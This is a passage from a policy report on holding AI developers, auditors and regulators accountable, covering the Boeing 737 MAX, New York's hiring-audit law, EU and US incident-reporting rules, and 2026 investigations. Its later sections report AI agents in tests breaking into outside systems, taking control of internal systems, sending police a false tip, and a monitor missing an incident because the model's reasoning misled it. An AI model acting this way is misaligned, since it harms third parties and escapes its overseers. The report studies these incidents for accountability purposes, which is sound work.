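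Public auditors who work outside the executive are harder to remove, but they can only recommend changes. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, made recommendations in 2023 on how New York City's agencies use AI. When his office checked again in 2026, the city had only partly carried them out (City & State, 2026). The second audit at least let the public see which promises the city had kept.

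Judicial review lets a court order a regulator to reconsider a decision or perform a duty, but it works poorly against inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution had asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection, and the FDA had declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce unless a statute gives them a standard for judging it. A legislature that wants courts to review an AI regulator's inaction would have to write such a standard into the law.

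### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing, its staff and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had all made mistakes, but they faced very different consequences.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights, a false reading set it off repeatedly until the crew lost control.

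The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Under a long-standing system of delegation, some Boeing employees examined designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegation meant the FAA didn't have to hire a specialist for every system, but it left fewer people there who knew the aircraft well enough to ask the right questions.

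Boeing also failed to give the FAA important safety information. It had first described MCAS as software that worked only at high speed and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but it did not send the FAA's certification engineers a revised safety assessment. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that, in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic.

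But the FAA can't blame everything on missing information. In December 2018, after the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

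#### The pilot

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the FAA group that set the training requirements. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator training, and Forkner had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS worked at low speed, and he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors alleged that he then hid the change. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. He was the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes.

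Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

#### The company

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. According to ch-aviation, the department agreed the same day to postpone the prosecution and eventually drop it if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. A judge found in 2023 that the department had violated the rights of the families of the dead by not consulting them, but he did not undo the deal.

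The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The families' lawyer, in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), presents the blowout as proof that Boeing had failed to meet its safety obligations. The department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because he objected to how the parties planned to choose an independent monitor.

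The department then decided not to prosecute. In exchange, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, Fortune (2025) reports. The agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but believed he had no authority to reject it.

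The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled on 31 March that the department had not violated the families' rights by making this last agreement. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing has therefore paid large sums without a criminal conviction. The company, which once checked its own designs for the FAA, will now also pick its own compliance adviser.

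#### The regulator

No FAA official faced criminal charges, and *Varig* would be a serious obstacle for families who wanted to sue over the FAA's decision to delegate. Congressional committees did examine the FAA in detail, and in December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that changes an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who work on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can be fined. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about critical design features before it delegates them.

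The law improved some things. An expert panel it set up reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff, which made retaliation against them harder, though still possible. But the law mainly reformed how the FAA approves designs, and the next serious failure happened in a factory. The fuselage panel that blew off the Alaska Airlines aircraft was missing four bolts, and in 2025 the NTSB named the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits as a contributing factor.

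An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's delegated staff, since it could not be part of the developer. But the regulator could still lose expertise in the same way. If IVOs do all the testing, the Under Secretary's office may gradually become unable to tell whether a report has left something out. A developer might also change a model after describing it, as Boeing did with MCAS, so the duty to report changes matters as much as the first review.

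### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the clearest evidence so far of how a regulator oversees AI audits. Since July 2023, the law has required employers in the city to commission a yearly independent audit of certain automated tools they use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The auditor tests whether the tool favours people of one sex or race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

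For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit report.

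These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer with no published audit might also not use such a tool, or might have hidden the report on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

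The published audits were suspiciously good. They report "impact ratios", which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

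An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to hide it unless the city is likely to notice a missing report. Wright and colleagues calculate that a full year of violations at the top daily rate would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit would help the people suing.

The city was unlikely to notice. As of September 2024, the department had received no complaints (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

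#### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law during its first two years. The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

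The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditors' independence and the data they had used. The department had largely not used its official workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office.

The comparison does not show how many employers break the law. The 17 findings are potential violations, and several may concern one company. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, some of which Wright and colleagues' project had helped to compile. Neither the department nor the comptroller examined a sample of employers that had published nothing, which might have committed the most serious violations.

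The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because a department that loses most complaints and rarely looks for violations would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and consult the technology office. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up its own process for finding violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the comptroller had found, though it might review some.

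Wright and colleagues had blamed part of this on the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits under the law, report that the comptroller considered proactive enforcement lawful but rarely used. The department's review of 32 companies supports the comptroller's view, since officials could read documents on public websites without a complaint. Finding employers that have published nothing would be harder, and the city might need a clearer power to demand their records.

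#### Changes in 2026

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In the autumn Levine described an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

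These changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely. But Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still treated stricter enforcement in August as only a possibility if the department followed the comptroller's advice. The department also enforces many other laws. At the end of 2025 its labour office had 43 staff, including 13 investigators, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics*. The office received 2,494 complaints that year, including hundreds about time off and work schedules. If the new staff mostly handle those complaints, the hiring law may get little more attention than before.

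### Designing an AI regulator that has to answer

The comptroller could criticise the department because he could compare its work with a law and a written procedure. A published mandate that states what a regulator must do, and how often, gives an auditor or a court a standard to check the regulator's work against. But it also makes the regulator less flexible, since officials who must inspect every reviewer once a year have less time for the most suspicious ones. Lawmakers could set a minimum number of inspections and leave the rest to the regulator's judgement.

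The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over companies that build general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies, with the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk duties. It can also demand documents and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act mostly permits the Commission to act rather than requiring it to. The AI Office could supervise poorly, for example by never evaluating a model, without necessarily breaking the law, and this would make a failure harder for an auditor to prove.

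#### Staff

The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025. Some of them fund research or encourage businesses to adopt AI, so fewer are available to supervise developers. Even all 125 would be fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought a public auditor might need. Outside experts can carry out evaluations, but the AI Office would still need staff who can decide what to test and judge whether the results are credible. The FAA's experience with MCAS shows what can go wrong without such staff.

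National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including hiring tools like those Local Law 144 covers. EU countries had to name these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. The Commission cited these delays as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The authorities now have until December 2027 to prepare, so nobody can yet judge how they enforce those rules.

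The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money and staff, including people who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. Every two years the country must report to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate. This is a useful check that New York's department did not have, although a government that underfunds its regulator is unlikely to admit it. An independent auditor could test the country's report by submitting trial complaints, as the comptroller did.

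#### Reasons for not acting

Regulators often fail by doing nothing, which leaves no decision for anyone to examine. A law could require a regulator to publish its reasons within a fixed period whenever it doesn't act on a serious warning, such as an IVO's opinion that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Under such a law, the FAA would have had to explain in December 2018, before the second crash, why it accepted a forecast of 15 more crashes while Boeing repaired the software. Officials might still have made the same decision.

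Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The EU's data protection law goes further by requiring the authority to tell the complainant about the progress or outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. Lawmakers could copy that rule for AI, but answering each complainant would take staff time, and a busy authority might send everyone the same reply. A duty to give full reasons would therefore work best for a short list of serious warnings.

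#### Promotion and supervision

A regulator that also has to promote an industry may hesitate to announce that the industry's products are dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government broke up the agency that both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the FAA still relied too heavily on Boeing two decades later. Separating promotion from regulation removes one source of pressure but leaves others, such as the regulator's dependence on the company's expertise.

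The EU has not separated promoting AI from regulating it. The AI Office has units for innovation as well as for regulation and safety. The AI Act also requires national authorities to set up "sandboxes", in which companies develop AI under official guidance. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it, though the company must still compensate people it harms. This encourages companies to ask for help early. But if the guidance was wrong, the authority would be judging a system it had helped to design, and penalising the company would mean admitting the authority's own mistake.

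The FRONTIER Act would create a similar tension by placing the Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Moving AI supervision to a new agency would reduce the conflict but would take time, and a small country may not have enough AI specialists for two bodies. Such a country could keep one authority in which one group of officials runs the sandbox and another decides on penalties and reports directly to parliament.

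## How incidents are recorded, reported and investigated

To find out why the bank's agent sent money to the wrong accounts, an investigator would have to reconstruct each transfer from records of the customer's request, the version of the agent that handled it, the instructions the developer and the bank had given the agent, and any staff approval. The bank probably holds some of these records and the developer holds others. If either has deleted its records, nobody may be able to tell whether the testing was careless or the fault was one that no test would have found.

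### Which records exist and who holds them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale. The Act specifies exactly what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, has much more freedom to decide what to log.

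Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. An employer that uses a hiring tool over the internet may control very few of them. The employer may still have to explain its decision, because Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision that relied on a high-risk system and significantly affects them.

Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log what goes in and what comes out, but not the model version, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped a particular result. The supplier may also update or replace the model, so a tool that passed a test in spring may behave differently in autumn. A deployer can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the supplier to keep version records and hand them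 over after an incident, but a small employer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep records. In August 2026 Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test in January. If the company had kept its transcripts for only six months, it might have deleted the evidence before anyone looked.

Even complete logs can be disputed, because the company that holds them may be a suspect. Du and Chen point out that engineers design most logs for debugging, and that such logs do not prove who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in or whether any are missing. In the system they propose, the vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator would all hold the same digital fingerprint of the record, so any of them could detect a later change. That precaution makes more sense for factory robots and bank transfers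 than for a chatbot that drafts emails.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In practice, a provider would isolate the faulty version and keep a copy. California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule. It requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published safety documents for five years, but that text would not show what a model did on a particular day.

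### When a developer has to report

The table lists the main reporting rules in the EU, California and New York. In practice, the Article 73 duties will begin with the other rules on high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's code of practice binds only the developers that have signed its safety chapter.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
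| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
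| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury after loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
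| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. If a model breaks into a company's computers and copies its files, but nobody is hurt and the damage is well short of a catastrophe, the developer may not have to report it. The clause on deception might apply if the model also deceived its developer. But that clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers an incident that began in a test. The EU code covers break-ins more directly because it lists cybersecurity breaches separately.

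If a very broad trigger required companies to send a full report on every incident, officials could easily miss the few that mattered. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports on the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining in September. Lawmakers could instead require a full report whenever a model acts on outside systems without permission, and a periodic count of minor cases.

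The deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that seldom checks its records will have fewer deadlines to meet than one that checks them every day. An auditor could correct for this by staging incidents and testing whether the developer's monitoring detects them.

None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. An official might pass on the news, but the organisation could then be days late in changing its passwords.

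The bank's developer would probably not have to report the wrongful transfers under any of these rules. The agent was not a high-risk system, and the loss was far too small to count as a catastrophe under California or New York law. If the bank were in the EU, it might have to report the transfers itself under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks to notify their supervisor of a major computer incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

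### Break-ins during tests in 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach began while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before either company had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI's staff to the test. On 20 July they compared evidence with Hugging Face and told it that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

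Counting from 20 July, OpenAI was quicker than any of the laws in the table would require. But a technical report that OpenAI published later gives several earlier dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw instances of internet access that the company's rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
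- On 5 July, after a second alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July did not mention the earlier alerts, though the company had just begun to investigate. Within days, outsiders were asking for more information (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short update. The technical report eventually acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

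OpenAI led the investigation and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour and agreed to publish their own findings. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the work. All of these investigators belonged to OpenAI or depended on it for access.

#### Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the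 partner that had built the test environments. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic told the public on 30 July.

An outside review led to the discovery of the fourth incident, which happened in January. While Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR in August, it realised that its first search had missed some. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from before and after the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it.

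Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

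AI models pose a new difficulty for investigators because a model's written reasoning can look like a confession or an alibi but may be neither. Anthropic checked such reasoning by restarting a model partway through an incident and changing the evidence it saw. In the most serious case, stronger hints that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Air accident investigators cannot rerun a crash this way, but rerunning an AI incident requires the model and the full transcript, and the developer usually controls both.

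Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

#### The White House mandate

In October, Anthropic told the US government about more incidents, none of them break-ins, which it had discovered in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. The department processed none of them. Another incident involved one of the company's models sending Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

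The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October that every AI company must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It also expected Anthropic to tell the affected organisations and the public, which fills the gap in the state laws. The Force called the process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. "Immediately" is also hard to apply when a company may take weeks to understand an incident.

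Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system for developers to warn the government early. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

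### Finding causes without assigning blame

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, names an accident's probable cause and recommends changes. Under its rules, it does not try to determine anyone's liability, and its investigations have no opposing sides. It cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft. The Transportation Department has 90 days to reply to any recommendation the NTSB addresses to it.

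When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an accident, the companies involved usually take part. A manufacturer lends engineers who know the equipment, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to join them. The board can remove a company that breaks its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash because the company had released information before the board had checked it. Investigators get expertise the board could not afford to employ, but a company's engineers may steer them away from the company's mistakes. RAND, a research institute, warned of this conflict of interest in *Safety in the Skies*, its study of the board from around 2000.

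In lawsuits for damages, federal law bars courts from admitting the report in which the board analyses an accident and names the probable cause. Courts may admit the investigators' factual reports, which contain measurements, records and descriptions. Investigators can testify about the facts they found but not give an opinion on who or what was to blame.

Suppose a similar board investigated the bank's agent. The customers could show a jury the board's finding that the agent had misread foreign account numbers since an update in March. They could not use its conclusion that the developer's poor testing was the probable cause, so they would have to hire their own expert to argue that. The rule makes lawsuits more expensive, but it gives the developer's engineers less reason to be guarded with investigators.

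#### How to punish recklessness as well

A no-blame investigation would be a poor response to a developer that knew its agent was misdirecting money and kept selling the agent. American transport law deals with this by allowing separate proceedings. The ban on using the board's report covers civil claims for damages, so it does not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, as one did against the safety driver in Tempe. If the evidence suggests that someone caused an accident through an intentional crime, the FBI can take the lead in the investigation.

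Aviation treats near misses similarly. Pilots and other staff can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. It does not do this for crimes or deliberate violations.

An AI law could copy this distinction by keeping an investigator's conclusions and what staff say in interviews out of lawsuits, while leaving the developer's emails and logs available to courts. If the law shielded those records too, a developer could hand an incriminating email to the investigator and then claim that nobody else may use it.

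#### Proposals for an AI investigation board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, partly modelled on the NTSB. The closest the United States has come is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that began work in 2022. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach in which hackers linked to China read American officials' email. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, later realised it had no firm evidence for that explanation, and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board.

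That episode is good evidence for an outside investigator, since Anthropic's first explanation also needed correcting. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

An AI board would therefore need a statute, members whom a minister could not easily dismiss, and the power to demand transcripts and access to models. A small staff could not investigate tens of thousands of incidents, so the board would have to be selective. It could take the few in which a model acted outside its permitted systems or several companies had made the same mistake. In the 2026 cases, METR did part of this job under contract, so it could investigate only what OpenAI or Anthropic had agreed to.

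Such a board would be worth creating even if it had to hire from a small pool of experts. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked have so far had to rely mostly on the developers to explain what went wrong.

#### The Federal Trade Commission's enquiries

The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, serves a different purpose because it is looking for violations of the law. It began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the public learned of it on 30 September, a day after company leaders signed the White House accord on self-regulation.

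On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received such demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

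The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but that power does not fit these incidents well because the direct victims were mostly other companies and the models had not yet reached consumers in the form that did the damage. The agency would have a clearer case if it found that a developer had advertised safeguards that its own staff knew were weak. Even then, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation under this power. It normally has to obtain an order first and can seek a fine if the company breaks it.

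The enquiries may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its records without being asked, published what it found and now has to hand over documents for possible use in a lawsuit. A competitor that never searched would have less to hand over. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force that wants companies to report immediately, so a company's lawyers may advise it to tell the task force as little as possible. The government could reduce this problem by promising lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and fully, and higher ones for those it conceals. The FTC could still pursue a developer that had lied to its customers.

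### A test for assigning causes

An investigator can begin with five questions about any harm from a reviewed system:

1. Did the developer hide a danger or ignore a warning?
2. Did the deployer misuse the system, for example by going against its instructions?
3. Did the reviewer depart from its stated method, or certify more than it had tested?
4. Did the regulator leave a specific warning unanswered?
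5. If none of these happened, could anyone have discovered the danger with the methods available at the time?

She should ask the first four questions in every case and not stop at the first "yes", because several parties may have failed at once. For each failure, she then has to ask whether it made any difference. Du and Chen's system separates these points as negligence law does, by asking whether a party had a duty, whether it broke the duty, whether the breach affected the outcome and how much harm resulted. For example, a reviewer that forgot a test did its job badly, but it did not cause the loss if the test would not have revealed the fault anyway.

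Du and Chen also measure how much each failure mattered. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before that party's conduct alone decided the outcome. Suppose the bank's developer and its reviewer each skipped a test of foreign payments, and either test would have exposed the fault in time. Either party alone could have prevented the loss, so *k* is 0 and both have a degree of 1. Now suppose the developer and the bank each introduced a separate error, and each error was enough to misdirect the money. Preventing the loss would have required correcting both errors, so *k* is 1 and each party has a degree of ½.

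The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so a court cannot use them as shares of damages. But they are grounds for rejecting the excuse that someone else should have caught the fault, because when several layers of review each could have stopped a harm, adding another careless layer does not reduce the responsibility of the others.

The fifth question protects people from blame for real accidents. In Du and Chen's experiments, AI judges that read an incident's record always named a culprit, even in cases the researchers had constructed so that nobody was at fault. Human investigators under public pressure may do the same.

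#### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI missed warnings, but the public evidence does not show that it hid the danger. Its staff investigated the alert on 27 June but misjudged it. Stopping that test run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents later got out through a different weakness. The decision to resume testing on 7 July probably mattered more. By then staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal system, and the breach could not have happened as it did if testing had not resumed. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' earlier behaviour. That explains the decision but does not excuse the company, which was responsible for getting the information to them.

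The test had no deployer, because it was internal and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. No outside reviewer had approved the test run, and no American regulator had a duty to inspect it. Nobody could have known about the particular software weakness in advance. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and attack an internal system in early July, so the company cannot claim such an escape was unimaginable.

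#### The Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's main failure was not looking for problems. It acknowledged that it could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the tests as they ran and read the transcripts more thoroughly. It had also seen milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models. But its testing before release had given no warning of anything this severe, so part of the answer to the fifth question is that current methods were inadequate.

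Irregular's part is harder to judge. It built the environments where all four incidents happened, and Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If the companies had agreed to seal the environments off, Irregular departed from the plan. If the plan was unclear, both should have noticed. Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was making its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is generous and probably helps engineers speak openly, but it leaves the public without an account of what Irregular did wrong. Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

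These cases also bear on the third question, because they show that an evaluator can cause harm as well as fail to detect it, since a test of dangerous abilities is itself dangerous. In the clearest example, the UK AI Security Institute had chosen to connect the model to the internet, so an investigator would have to ask whether that was reasonable and what precautions the institute took. The institute is also a public body, and an investigator from the same government might find it difficult to criticise.

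#### Correcting the fault

Both developers have changed how they work. OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype and restricted access to its stored copies, which also preserves evidence. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can halt a test and who tells the affected parties. If those rules had existed in June, the staff on call might not have had to decide alone whether to stop the run. Anthropic has improved its monitoring and set security requirements for its outside testers.

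The repairs are incomplete. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of the company's new monitoring methods would still have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised changes after their own investigations, but no public authority is required to check whether those changes work. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days, and it can order a recall. The US National Transportation Safety Board has no such power, but it publishes its recommendations and tracks whether recipients carry them out. An AI board could at least do the same for the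 companies' promises.

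## How victims are compensated and the cost is divided

Even if an investigator finds why the bank's agent misdirected the money, the customers still need a legal claim against someone who can pay. Their quickest claim is probably against the bank. EU payments law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, with few exceptions, and American law gives consumers similar but slower protection. The bank would then have to seek compensation from the developer.

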